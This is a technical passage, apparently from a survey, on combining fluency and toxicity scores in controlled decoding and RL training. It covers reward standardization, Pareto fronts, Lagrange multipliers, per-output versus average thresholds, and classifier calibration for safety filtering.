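Another of their experiments supports the point that constant factors are harmless. For translation into Japanese, they measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used those values throughout training, which amounts to giving each reward a fixed weight. This also prevented the problem, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. A fixed weight can therefore be good enough if the scales are measured first and stay about the same.

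In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to the original complaint about small scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, correctness still improved, but none of the model's test outputs had the right format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of outputs had the right format, compared with 81% when each reward was standardized separately.

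Ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards and succeeds, so unequal ranges can't be the whole explanation. It likely succeeds in part because some groups contain only equally correct answers. Only format varies within those groups, and dividing by the small standard deviation scales this small difference up to a full-sized signal.

### Standardizing scores during decoding

The same idea applies to decoding. One could draw a set of unsteered continuations for a prompt, measure the standard deviation σ of each score, and use λ/σ as its weight. Subtracting the mean is unnecessary because constants cancel.

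The continuations should all be for the same prompt. *GoLongRL* (2026) notes that in training, pooling scores from many prompts mixes the variation among answers with differences in how hard the prompts are. For toxicity, a pooled standard deviation would mostly reflect that some prompts invite more toxic continuations than others, which is irrelevant to choosing between two continuations of one prompt. If single prompts give unstable estimates, an alternative is the method in *GoLongRL*, which averages the within-prompt variances over the task.

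The drawback of standardizing is that it makes large and small differences between scores look the same. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}. Both become {−1.22, 0, 1.22} after standardizing, although the differences in the first group are ten times as large. In a diagnostic run, training improved faster and reached a higher peak without dividing by the standard deviation.

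The rewards here were different from GDPO's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues added two rewards with unequal ranges, while the reward here was a graded measure of quality whose size was already meaningful.

This drawback is serious for toxicity because the sampler would reduce fluency most where there is hardly any toxicity to remove. If the continuations of a harmless prompt all have toxicities between 0.01 and 0.03, σ might be 0.01, and a standardized weight of 1 becomes an actual weight of 100. For a provocative prompt with a σ of 0.3, the actual weight is only 3.3.

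Small standard deviations also magnify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, in training with GRPO, the minimum error in the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. All else being equal, a standard deviation ten times smaller means a minimum error 100 times larger. A lower limit on σ reduces both problems but adds a parameter to choose.

Equal scales don't make the weights easy to interpret either. In another GDPO experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, standardizing the rewards for correctness and length separately. To prioritize correctness, they lowered the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition-level test, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share changed clearly only at 0.25. They argue that short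 answers are much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model learns brevity first at almost any weight.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, where a nearly perfect reward keeps its influence after standardizing. They multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward's position between its minimum (0) and maximum (1), and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 1, a reward at 95% of its range gets a tenth of the weight of one at 50%. This gave higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, although each setting had only one training run. The correction needs known limits for every reward, so it would suit a classifier probability but not −log P.

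### Equalizing the gradients

A gradient method can also balance the pushes directly. GradNorm, a technique for training one network on several tasks, adjusts the tasks' weights so that their gradients stay comparable in size. A simple version for decoding would recalculate the weight at every step:

λ = c · ‖∇ log P‖ / ‖∇f‖

The double bars denote the length of the gradient, and c is the desired ratio between the sizes of the classifier's and the language model's contributions to the update. When c = 1, the two contributions are equal in size.

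This completely removes the effect of saturation, because the gradients of p, −log(1 − p) and the logit all point in the same direction and are identical once their lengths are equal. But the push away from toxicity no longer fades when the text becomes harmless, and is as strong relative to fluency at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.99. A user still has to choose c, and no value of c corresponds to a particular level of toxicity.

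Because λ now depends on the current text, the combined push is generally not the gradient of any energy. The sampler then has no target distribution exp(−E)/Z, and Mix and Match's acceptance test has no energies to compare.

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, equalize the scale of logits instead of gradients. Their method, DAB, first writes a text from left to right, then uses the classifier's gradient to sample a better token for each position. It writes the text again with a bias towards tokens whose embeddings are close to the sampled ones, and repeats the cycle. At each position, DAB rescales the bias to the same norm as the language model's logits, and a weight set by hand then controls its strength.

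The rescaling makes one weight more likely to work at every position, but the norm is a questionable measure of the logits' scale. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities but can change the norm a lot. Using the standard deviation of the logits instead would avoid this.

Pynadath and Zhang blame sampling in a continuous space, more than differences in scale, for the problems with energy-based decoding. They observe that earlier methods balance fluency and control poorly "even with extensive tuning". As a check, they gave BOLT the same rescaling, and it still did worse than DAB. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that MuCoLA's sampler can miss its target distribution badly. Correcting the scales is worthwhile, but it cannot fix a sampler that doesn't sample from the distribution its energy defines.

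### Signs of a scale problem

The most direct check is to record how much each weighted term changes between candidates. If −log P typically varies by 10 nats and λf by 0.1, the classifier has almost no effect on the result. For a gradient method, the lengths of the weighted gradients at each step give similar information. Without such records, the outputs provide some clues.

| What the practitioner sees | Likely cause | How to check |
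|---|---|---|
| Changing the weight has no effect, until a large change suddenly does | The weights tried are far from the useful range, or one goal is much easier than the other | Try weights that differ by factors of ten |
| Short outputs are clean and long ones are toxic | Fluency differences grow with length | Compare toxicity by length at one weight |
| Mildly toxic drafts improve and very toxic ones don't | The classifier has saturated | Compare the gradients at p = 0.5 and p = 0.99 |
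| One score is excellent and the text is useless, for example in the wrong language | One term dominates the sum, or its score has a loophole | Read the best-scoring outputs |
| Harmless prompts produce stilted text | Standardizing or gradient equalization has enlarged trivial differences | Look for very large effective weights |
| Results change after a classifier update with the same accuracy | The new classifier is more or less confident | Compare the logits of both on the same texts |
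| No weight gives acceptable text | The sampler may be at fault | Check whether outputs have higher energy than good texts written by hand |

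## Trade-offs that no fixed weight selects

Putting all the scores on one scale makes a useful weight easier to find, if one exists. For some good texts, no weight will select them because of where they lie relative to the other candidates, and rescaling a score doesn't change that.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If the measures are −log P and toxicity, both better when lower, a text with 66 nats and a toxicity of 0.45 dominates one with 68 nats and 0.6. Nobody who cares only about these measures would choose the second text. The Pareto front is the set of texts that no other text dominates. Moving along it improves one measure only by worsening the other.

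If every weight is positive, the text with the lowest energy is always on the Pareto front, because any text that dominated it would have a lower energy still. The reverse isn't true. Consider three continuations of the same prompt:

| Text | −log P | Toxicity | Energy, λ = 5 | Energy, λ = 11 | Energy, λ = 12 | Energy, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.90 | 64.5 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
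| B | 66 | 0.45 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| C | 70 | 0.05 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the front. B has a lower energy than A only if 0.45λ > 6, or λ above about 13.3, and a lower energy than C only if 0.4λ < 4, or λ below 10. No weight meets both conditions, so B is never selected. A has the lowest energy up to a weight of about 11.8, and C has the lowest above that. Raising the weight from 11 to 12 therefore lowers the toxicity of the output from 0.9 to 0.05.

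Standardizing the toxicity score doesn't help. Dividing it by its standard deviation σ means the weight has to be above 13.3σ and below 10σ, which is still impossible.

A threshold, the highest toxicity the user accepts, selects B. A threshold of 0.5 rules out A, and B is chosen over C because it is about 55 times as probable under the language model.

### Why a weighted sum skips some texts

Engineers often trace a Pareto front by minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives for many different weights. Das and Dennis (1997) examine the drawbacks of this technique in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*.

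Each text can be plotted as a point, with −log P on the horizontal axis and toxicity f on the vertical axis. Texts with the same energy lie on a straight line, −log P + λf = constant, and lower energies give parallel lines further down and to the left. The texts that minimize the energy lie on the lowest-energy line that contains any text. This is a supporting line, meaning that every text lies either on it or on its upper right side.

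Changing the weight changes only the slope of the line. The line can touch A or C, and at a weight of 11.8 it touches both. No weight selects B, because any line through B leaves A or C on the lower-energy side. At B's toxicity of 0.45, the straight segment from A to C has a −log P of 65.3 nats, which is 0.7 nats lower than B's 66. If B had a −log P below 65.3, some weights would select it.

A front is convex if none of its points lies behind a segment joining two others, and varying the weights can reach every point on it. If the front bulges the other way, it is concave, and weights reach only its ends. Many fronts have both convex and concave parts.

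The same thing can happen with any list of candidate texts. Duh, Sudoh and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Translate with Multiple Objectives*, illustrate it with ten translations rated from 0 to 1 on two measures of quality, where higher is better. Three of them have ratings of (0.3, 0.8), (0.4, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6). Let the first measure have a weight of p and the second a weight of 1 − p. The middle translation beats the first only if p is above 0.5, and it beats the last only if p is below 0.25. (The paper at one point gives the first translation's ratings as (0.4, 0.8), apparently a misprint, since that translation would dominate the middle one.)

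With gradient descent, the result also depends on where the search starts. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Korshunova uses the same optimizer to minimize the same two losses for two models, one with a convex front and one with a concave front. Changing the weight moves the solution smoothly along the convex front. On the concave front, every run ends near one of the two extremes, and the weight only changes how many starting points lead to each. Someone tuning such a system would see results jump between two bad outcomes and could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the weight needed finer tuning.

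### The form of the score matters

Rescaling a score doesn't change which outputs some weight can select, but taking a logarithm can. With −log(1 − p) as the toxicity score, A, B and C have scores of 2.30, 0.60 and 0.05. B then has a lower energy than A at weights above 3.5 and a lower energy than C at weights below 7.3. A weight of 5 therefore selects B, which no weight could do when the score was p.

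The front still contains the same three texts because the logarithm preserves their order, but the distances between them change. A drop from 0.9 to 0.45 now counts for much less than a drop from 0.45 to 0.05, so B looks like a better compromise.

This works for any increasing function that curves upwards, including −log(1 − p) and the square of p. Any text that some weight could select before can still be selected, and others may become selectable. If toxicity is squared, for instance, any weight between 9.9 and 20 selects B. Duh and colleagues mention a related remedy, raising every score to a suitable power before adding them, but point out that nobody knows the right power in advance.

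Even with the log form, −log(1 − p), no weight would select B if it had 68 nats instead of 66, while a threshold of 0.5 still would. But the log form makes this problem less common without extra computation, and it is also the better choice for gradient methods because of saturation.

### Why calculating the weight doesn't solve the problem

One might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a threshold ε and calculating the weight from it. The standard way to do this starts from the Lagrangian:

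L(y, λ) = −log P(y | x) + λ(f(y) − ε)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that is calculated rather than chosen by the user. For each λ, let g(λ) be the lowest value of L over all texts. The dual problem is to find the λ that maximizes g(λ). For any text that meets the threshold, the second term of L is zero or negative, so g(λ) cannot exceed the −log P of the most likely such text. If the maximum of g equals that −log P, the calculated multiplier is the right weight. If the maximum is lower, the difference is called the duality gap.

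With a threshold of 0.5, the three texts give:

- A: 60 + 0.4λ
- B: 66 − 0.05λ
- C: 70 − 0.45λ

The lowest of the three lines is A's until λ reaches 11.8, where it peaks at 64.7 nats, and then C's, which falls. The best acceptable text is B, at 66 nats, so the duality gap is 1.3 nats.

The gap matters when someone uses the calculated weight of 11.8, because A and C then tie for the lowest energy and B is 0.7 above them. The minimizer returns either A, which violates the threshold, or C, which has 4 nats more than necessary. The calculated weight gives the best possible straight line, but no weight selects B because B isn't on any supporting line.

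Korshunova finds the same failure with gradient descent. On the concave front, some runs violated the constraint when the multiplier was calculated first and then held fixed during minimization. In the MuCoCO paper, Kumar and colleagues likewise object that solving the dual "again leads to a linear trade-off". They instead update the multiplier as the text changes, with damping to reduce oscillations, so the search doesn't have to minimize any one weighted sum.

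### What MuCoCO's example shows

The case for this in text generation rests largely on the MuCoCO paper's plot of a single translation. It covers 100 gradient steps, and the threshold on the loss for similarity in meaning is 0.15. (The paper defines this loss as a cosine similarity, but an upper limit of 0.15 makes sense only for a distance, such as one minus the similarity.)

Kumar and colleagues compare three approaches:

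| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, several settings | One loss falls and the other doesn't |
| Multipliers updated without damping | Both losses fluctuate |
| Multipliers updated with damping | Both losses fall smoothly |

The plot illustrates well why someone would want to adjust the weights during decoding. The shape of the front and the different scales could explain why the fixed weights failed, but so could a search that got stuck. Kumar and colleagues warn that their optimization is highly non-convex and may end in a local minimum where the constraints aren't satisfied.

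A search stuck in a local optimum can easily be mistaken for a concave front, as an experiment by Duh and colleagues shows. They tuned an English-to-Japanese translation system on BLEU and on RIBES, a measure of word order, using either weighted sums of the two measures or a method that rewarded translations for being on the Pareto front. The Pareto method generally gave better trade-offs. It also reached a RIBES of 0.685, compared with 0.68 for a system tuned on RIBES alone. A concave front can't explain that higher score, because the best possible RIBES is at the end of the front, which a weight of 1 on RIBES and 0 on BLEU can select. Duh and colleagues attribute the difference to local optima, which the more varied search escaped.

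Testing the shape of the front directly would require finding a text that meets the threshold and checking whether it lies behind the line segment between two other texts. The MuCoCO plot doesn't include this check.

### Do neural scores make the front non-convex?

Kumar and colleagues state that because neural networks define all their objectives, "the Pareto front in our case is non-convex". They don't prove this, and it doesn't follow. A neural network is usually a non-convex function of its input, so its graph can have many dips and bumps. The front, however, is the set of best available combinations of scores. If two objectives used the same non-convex network, one text would be best for both, and the front would be a single point.

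Nor do the sources that they cite settle the matter. One is Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, who study the training of one network on several tasks. They demonstrate the failure of weighted sums on two artificial functions:

f₁ = 1 − exp(−‖x − a‖²) and f₂ = 1 − exp(−‖x + a‖²)

where a is a vector of length 1. Both functions are to be made small. At x = a, the scores are 0 and 0.98, and at x = −a they are reversed. Halfway between, both are 0.63. With equal weights, the balanced solution has a total of 1.26 and the extremes have 0.98, so the extremes win. In 100 runs with random weights, Lin and colleagues found only extreme solutions.

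These functions involve no neural network and were chosen because their front is concave, so the result doesn't show how common concave fronts are. The result also depends on the form of the scores. Applying −log(1 − f) to each function gives the squared distances ‖x − a‖² and ‖x + a‖², which are convex, so weighted sums of them reach every point on the front.

In the same paper, fixed weights did give intermediate results for a real network that estimated a car camera's position and direction. As the weight on position rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.75, the position error fell from 9.9 to 7.8 and 7.6 metres, while the direction error rose from 2.2 to 2.3 and 2.6 degrees. Lin and colleagues found better solutions with their own method, but the fixed weights still controlled the trade-off.

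The MuCoCO paper also cites Korshunova's companion post about multipliers. That post doesn't support a general claim about neural networks either, because Korshunova writes that the shape of the front is always unknown in practice.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove that weighted sums generally miss part of the front in two-layer linear networks whose tasks share a very narrow hidden layer. They note that earlier work mostly relied on hypothetical examples. They also trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict three of the forces in a robot arm. Even with 100,000 random weightings, the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. Two methods designed for multiple objectives found balanced solutions in the middle.

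But Hu and colleagues also show that the front shrinks to a single point once the network is wide enough to fit every task perfectly, so using a neural network doesn't by itself determine the front's shape. Their setting also differs from decoding, because training varies the network's parameters, while decoding keeps the networks fixed and varies the text.

Experiments with larger models are less discouraging for fixed weights. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models with about 120 million parameters to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%, which amounts to varying a fixed weight, and compared the results with those of five specialized algorithms. Every algorithm landed on the trade-off curve that the fixed weights traced. This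 is weaker evidence for fixed weights than it seems, because the algorithms' own weights barely moved in most runs, which made them unlikely to find anything that fixed weights miss. Still, the fixed weights gave a useful range of trade-offs rather than two extremes.

A simpler reason to expect unreachable trade-offs in text is that the candidates are separate points. In a large collection of points, some members of the front will almost always lie behind the segment between two others, even if the scores come from a word list. Whether this matters depends on the size of the gaps. Missing B does no harm if weights can select texts with toxicities of 0.44 and 0.47 at about the same fluency, but it does if the nearest alternatives are A and C.

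None of these papers measures the gaps for language-model decoding. A practitioner can estimate them by drawing a few hundred candidates for each of several prompts and recording each candidate's −log P and toxicity. For each prompt, the practitioner then compares the most probable candidate under the toxicity threshold with the most probable candidate under it that some weight would select. If their −log P values usually differ by a fraction of a nat, the shape of the front isn't a practical problem for those prompts.

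### Random choices and average thresholds

The problem disappears if the system may choose its output at random and only the average toxicity matters. For training, Hu and colleagues suggest a remedy of this kind, keeping two networks and picking one at random for each prediction. The expected losses then lie on the straight segment between the two networks' losses, which fills in any concave part of the front.

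Suppose the system outputs A with probability 53% and C with probability 47%. The mean toxicity is then 0.5, and the mean −log P is 64.7, which is lower than B's 66 and equal to the value from the dual problem. The calculated multiplier is therefore correct if the system can choose randomly between texts, but not if it must settle on a single text.

The mixture meets an average threshold, which applies to the mean over many outputs. It doesn't meet a per-output threshold, which applies to each text, because 53% of the outputs have a toxicity of 0.9. With a chatbot, a harmless output for one reader doesn't help another reader who gets a toxic one.

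Sampling from the exponential tilt also spreads probability over several texts, but it includes B, even though B never has the lowest energy. If A, B and C were the only possible texts, a weight of 11 would give them probabilities of 53%, 19% and 28%. A weight of about 11.6 brings the mean toxicity down to 0.5. More generally, the set of probability distributions is convex and the mean toxicity is a linear function of the probabilities, so there is no duality gap. Some fixed weight therefore gives the distribution closest to the language model's own that meets the average threshold.

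When sampling, a fixed weight still can't enforce a per-output threshold. No finite weight rules out A, and no weight raises B's probability above 20%. A weight of 17 reduces A's probability to about 1%, but it also reduces B's to 6% and leaves about 93% for C. Sampling from the unweighted language model and discarding every text with a toxicity above 0.5 would produce B 98% of the time.

The non-convexity argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a fixed weight when the system must return one best text or when every output must meet a threshold. It does not count against using a fixed weight for sampling when only the average score must meet the threshold.

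Systems that draw several samples and keep one can combine the two approaches. With a weight of 11, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 16 samples is B. Ranking the samples by energy would still discard B in favour of A or C. Removing the samples above the threshold, then keeping the one with the highest probability under the language model, would return B.

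## Replacing a weight with a toxicity threshold

A threshold states the requirement in terms of the score itself. Instead of choosing a toxicity weight of 10, the user asks for a toxicity below 0.1. Kumar and colleagues set up the problem for MuCoLA in this way:

y ~ P(y | x), subject to fᵢ(y) ≤ εᵢ for every i

Here εᵢ is the threshold for the score fᵢ. MuCoLA adjusts the weights on the scores to meet these thresholds, so the user doesn't have to decide how many nats of fluency to give up for a harmless text.

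### The same texts in any unit

An upper limit of 0.1 on the toxicity probability p accepts the same texts as an upper limit of −2.2 on its logit, since log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2, or of 0.105 on −log(1 − p). The same holds for any strictly increasing function h of p, because h(p) is below h(0.1) exactly when p is below 0.1. Kumar and colleagues could therefore apply MuCoLA's thresholds to log-probabilities, which have better gradients, without changing which texts were acceptable.

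With thresholds, the scores also don't need a common unit. A user can require a toxicity score below 0.1 and at most three changed words without deciding how much toxicity must fall to justify changing one more word.

No weighted sum has this property. A new weight can make up for a change from probabilities to percentages, but not for a change from probabilities to logits. Suppose three texts have toxicity probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.6, and the weight on the probability is 5. The penalty rises by 0.3 nats from the first text to the second, and by 2.6 nats from the second to the third. The corresponding logits are −3.89, −2.44 and 0.41. Matching the first rise takes a weight of 0.21 on the logit, and matching the second takes 0.91, so no single weight on the logit gives the same distribution.

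### Per-output and average thresholds

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) call per-output thresholds pointwise constraints and average thresholds distributional constraints. In their example, a pointwise constraint requires every text to be about sports, and a distributional constraint, which a single text can't satisfy or violate, requires half of the texts to mention a female character.

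Meeting the threshold isn't enough to determine what the system should write. A model that generates only one acceptable text would also qualify, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024). Both papers therefore add a condition: the new distribution R should be as close as possible to the language model's distribution P. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

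KL(R‖P) = Σ R(y) · log( R(y) / P(y) )

This is how much higher, in nats, a text's log-probability is under R than under P, averaged over texts sampled from R. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For a per-output threshold, let A be the set of acceptable texts and P(A) their total probability under the language model. The closest distribution is P restricted to A. It gives every acceptable text the probability P(y)/P(A) and every other text zero. To see why, call the restricted distribution P_A. For any R that generates only acceptable texts,

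KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖P_A) − log P(A)

The last term is the same for every such R, so the divergence is smallest when R equals P_A.

Restricting P to acceptable texts leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) regard this as what separates proper conditioning from other ways of meeting a constraint. Suppose no word may have more than five letters. A sampler that checks only the next token can generate "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", after which every likely continuation breaks the rule. It can still finish with something permitted, but the language model may hardly ever produce the resulting text.

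The simplest way to sample from the restricted distribution is to draw texts from the language model until one passes, which takes 1/P(A) draws on average.

### Why an average threshold leads to a weight

A short proof shows why the closest distribution that meets an average threshold is an exponential tilt. If the language model's mean score is already at or below ε, nothing has to change. Otherwise, choose the λ for which the tilt

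Q(y) = P(y) · exp(−λf(y)) / Z

has a mean score of exactly ε. Raising λ lowers the mean at a rate equal to the variance of the score under Q, so there is one such λ for any ε between the lowest possible score and the language model's own mean. Substituting the formula for Q into the definition of the divergence gives, for any distribution R,

KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) − λ · mean_R(f) − log Z

If R meets the threshold, its mean score is at most ε, and the right-hand side is at least KL(R‖Q) − λε − log Z. KL(R‖Q) is never negative and is zero when R equals Q. Q therefore has the smallest divergence of any distribution that meets the threshold. Khalifa and colleagues take the general result from information geometry. It covers several scores at once and combinations of pointwise and distributional constraints.

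To compare the two targets with a tilt that uses a hand-chosen weight, suppose a language model can produce only three texts, U, V and W.

| | Toxicity | Language model | Every output at most 0.1 | Average at most 0.1 (λ ≈ 1.36) | Tilt with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.682 |
| V | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.319 | 0.303 |
| W | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.015 |
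| Mean toxicity | | 0.154 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| KL divergence from the language model | | 0 | 0.223 | 0.033 | 0.176 |

The tilt with a weight of 5 still produces W about once in 67 outputs. It also shifts probability between the two acceptable texts. U is 1.67 times as probable as V under the language model and under the per-output threshold, but 2.25 times as probable under the tilt. Raising the weight to 10 reduces W to less than one output in 1,000, but makes U three times as probable as V. With an even larger weight, the system would write almost nothing but U.

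The graded score causes this distortion, and a pass/fail score avoids it. Let f be 1 for a text above the threshold and 0 otherwise. A weight of 5 then gives probabilities of 0.624, 0.374 and 0.002, and a larger weight brings them as close as desired to the probabilities under the per-output threshold. Khalifa and colleagues express pointwise constraints with such binary scores. But a gradient method can't use a binary score directly, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

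### Does a weighted sum change the goal?

Kumar and colleagues object to weighted sums partly because the weights are difficult to tune. They consider it a bigger problem that a weighted sum samples from a modified distribution, when the original goal was to sample from the language model with constraints.

Enforcing any requirement that the language model doesn't already meet changes its distribution P, even if we only restrict P to acceptable texts. We should therefore ask whether a weighted sum changes P more than the requirement makes necessary.

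A weight on a graded score cannot reproduce a per-output threshold, because it keeps some unacceptable texts and changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable ones. Kumar and colleagues apply their thresholds to each output, so the objection to using a weight is correct for the problem they pose.

The objection fails for a threshold on average toxicity, because tilting the language model with the right weight changes it as little as possible while meeting the threshold. Even the weight of 5 in the example gives the distribution closest to the language model among those with a mean toxicity of at most 0.047. The only problem is that no one chose 0.047 as the threshold, which brings back the first objection, that people don't know which weight to choose.

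Sometimes the tilt is itself the goal. Du and colleagues describe controlled generation as sampling under soft constraints, where each text loses log-probability according to how badly it violates them. Another such goal is to sample from the language model's own nontoxic texts. If the classifier is accurate, Bayes' rule gives their distribution as a tilt with the score −log(1 − p) and a weight of 1. In the example, W then has a probability of 9%, because it has a 40% chance of being nontoxic. That is appropriate for a representative sample of nontoxic text, but anyone who doesn't want to release text with a 60% chance of being toxic needs a threshold.

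Thresholds also have drawbacks. With a threshold of 0.1, a text with a toxicity of 0.099 keeps its full relative probability while one with 0.101 loses all of it, and improvements below the threshold have no effect. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which introduces a decoding method called SITAlign, defends this indifference with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue their main goal and require only that everything else be good enough. This describes many requirements for politeness or length reasonably well. It is less convincing for toxicity, where most users would prefer 0.02 to 0.08 if the texts were equally good. Users could add a small weight below the threshold to reflect that preference, but they would then have to choose the weight.

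### What an average threshold permits

Safety training for language models often sets a threshold on average harmfulness. In the Safe RLHF formulation, as given in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), training maximizes a helpfulness reward while keeping the mean harmfulness score across all prompts and responses below a limit.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a response is safe if its cost is zero or less, and a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets an average threshold of zero even though the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half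 of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average threshold did not make it safer.

They replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe response counts no more than a barely safe one. The mean of this rectified cost is zero only if every response is safe, so requiring a zero mean constrains each output rather than just the average. For a toxicity threshold ε, the corresponding score is max(f − ε, 0). Training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses.

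Outputs with low toxicity can offset toxic ones in the mean only to a limited extent, because a toxicity probability can't go below zero. If the mean is at most 0.1, at most 20% of the outputs can have a toxicity of 0.5 or more, since a larger share would bring the mean above 0.1 even if all the other outputs scored zero. To guarantee that at most 1% of the outputs are this toxic, the threshold on the mean would have to be 0.005.

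A logit has no lower limit, so an average threshold on logits gives no such guarantee. The language model in the example has a mean toxicity of 0.154, which violates an average threshold of 0.1. But its mean logit is −2.6, which meets a threshold of −2.2, the logit of 0.1. Only per-output thresholds work the same way for probabilities and logits, so anyone who sets an average threshold has to specify which form of the score to average.

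If the threshold applies to average toxicity across all prompts, the closest distribution uses the same λ for every prompt, and low toxicity on harmless prompts can offset high toxicity on provocative ones. Keeping each prompt's average within the threshold generally requires a different λ for each prompt.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest threshold is the classifier's decision boundary. In the MuCoCO paper, Kumar and colleagues required a formality probability above 0.5, written as −log p < −log 0.5. They considered this the natural threshold because most neural classifiers are poorly calibrated and predict the label with the higher probability.

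A threshold of 0.5 treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that releasing a toxic text causes a loss C and discarding a harmless one causes a loss D. If p is an accurate probability that the text is toxic, the expected loss is pC from releasing it and (1 − p)D from discarding it. Releasing is better when p is below D/(C + D), which is 0.5 when C and D are equal. A threshold of 0.1 means that releasing a toxic text is nine times as bad as discarding a harmless one. Kumar and colleagues used 0.01 for MuCoLA's main toxicity experiment, which implies a ratio of 99.

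Similarity scores have no natural boundary. For style transfer, the MuCoCO paper set the thresholds to the average scores on a development set. This gave 0.15 for a distance between sentence embeddings and 0.4 for Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one sentence are from those of another in embedding space. For translation, the same procedure gave 0.2 for a cross-lingual distance.

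An average is a questionable cut-off. If the scores are spread evenly around it, about half of the development examples used to set the threshold would fail it. A percentile is clearer because a threshold at the 90th percentile accepts nine out of ten of those examples. Neither choice guarantees good output. Kumar and colleagues found that changing the similarity threshold could lead to repetition and disfluent text, and note that similarity is hard to define and varies with the writing style of the input.

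A threshold is easier to interpret when the scores are checked against outside judgments. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports such a check on responses that Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, gave to prompts from a safety dataset. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness from −36 to 0, where higher is better. The researchers divided this range into six equal bins with 20 responses each and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so the paper suggests −12 as a threshold.

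The experiment is a good template, but the sample is small. Only two of the six bins, apparently 40 responses, lie above −12. If 36 of those were harmless, the true share could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. The experiment also fills every bin equally, but a deployed system might produce many more responses just above −12 than near 0, which would lower the harmless share. The paper's claim that choosing a threshold "is not particularly challenging in practice" seems optimistic when up to a tenth of the accepted responses may be harmful.

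*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to account for sample size. The method generates several responses to each of a set of prompts and has people rate them all. For each possible cut-off on the machine score, it keeps each prompt's responses that score below the cut-off and records the worst human rating among them. It then calculates a measure of risk across the prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. Finally, it picks the highest cut-off for which the result stays within a chosen limit at that cut-off and at every lower one.

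Suppose the risk is the share of prompts for which at least one of the kept responses is toxic, and the limit is 5%. With 500 prompts and an observed share of 4%, the margin for 95% confidence is about 1.4 percentage points. Adding the margin gives 5.4%, which is over the limit, so the cut-off has to come down. An observed share of 3% would pass, because adding its margin gives about 4.3%.

The guarantee holds for large samples if future prompts come from the same population. It does not require a good classifier, but a poor one leads to a stricter cut-off, so the system more often declines to answer because no response passes. The method combines the two kinds of threshold by applying a cut-off to each output's machine score to limit the average human-rated risk across prompts. Chen and colleagues recommend risk measures that focus on the worst outcomes, such as the mean of the worst 5%,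 because an ordinary mean can be low despite rare severe cases.

### What a toxicity of 0.1 means

A classifier is calibrated if people would judge 10% of the texts it gives a toxicity of 0.1 to be toxic, and likewise for other scores. With such a classifier, a per-output threshold of 0.1 keeps the share of toxic outputs below 10%, and usually far below. In the three-text example, the share would be about 4%.

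Many classifiers are not well calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) used 12 benchmarks to test nine language models that screen prompts and responses for harmful content. The models tended to be overconfident and were poorly calibrated under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that helped in that study, divides every logit by a constant T. If T is 2, a reported toxicity of 0.1 becomes 0.25, because halving the logit changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. A true limit of 0.1 would then require a threshold of 0.012 on the uncorrected score. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the texts, so it helps in choosing the threshold but doesn't make any new set of accepted texts available.

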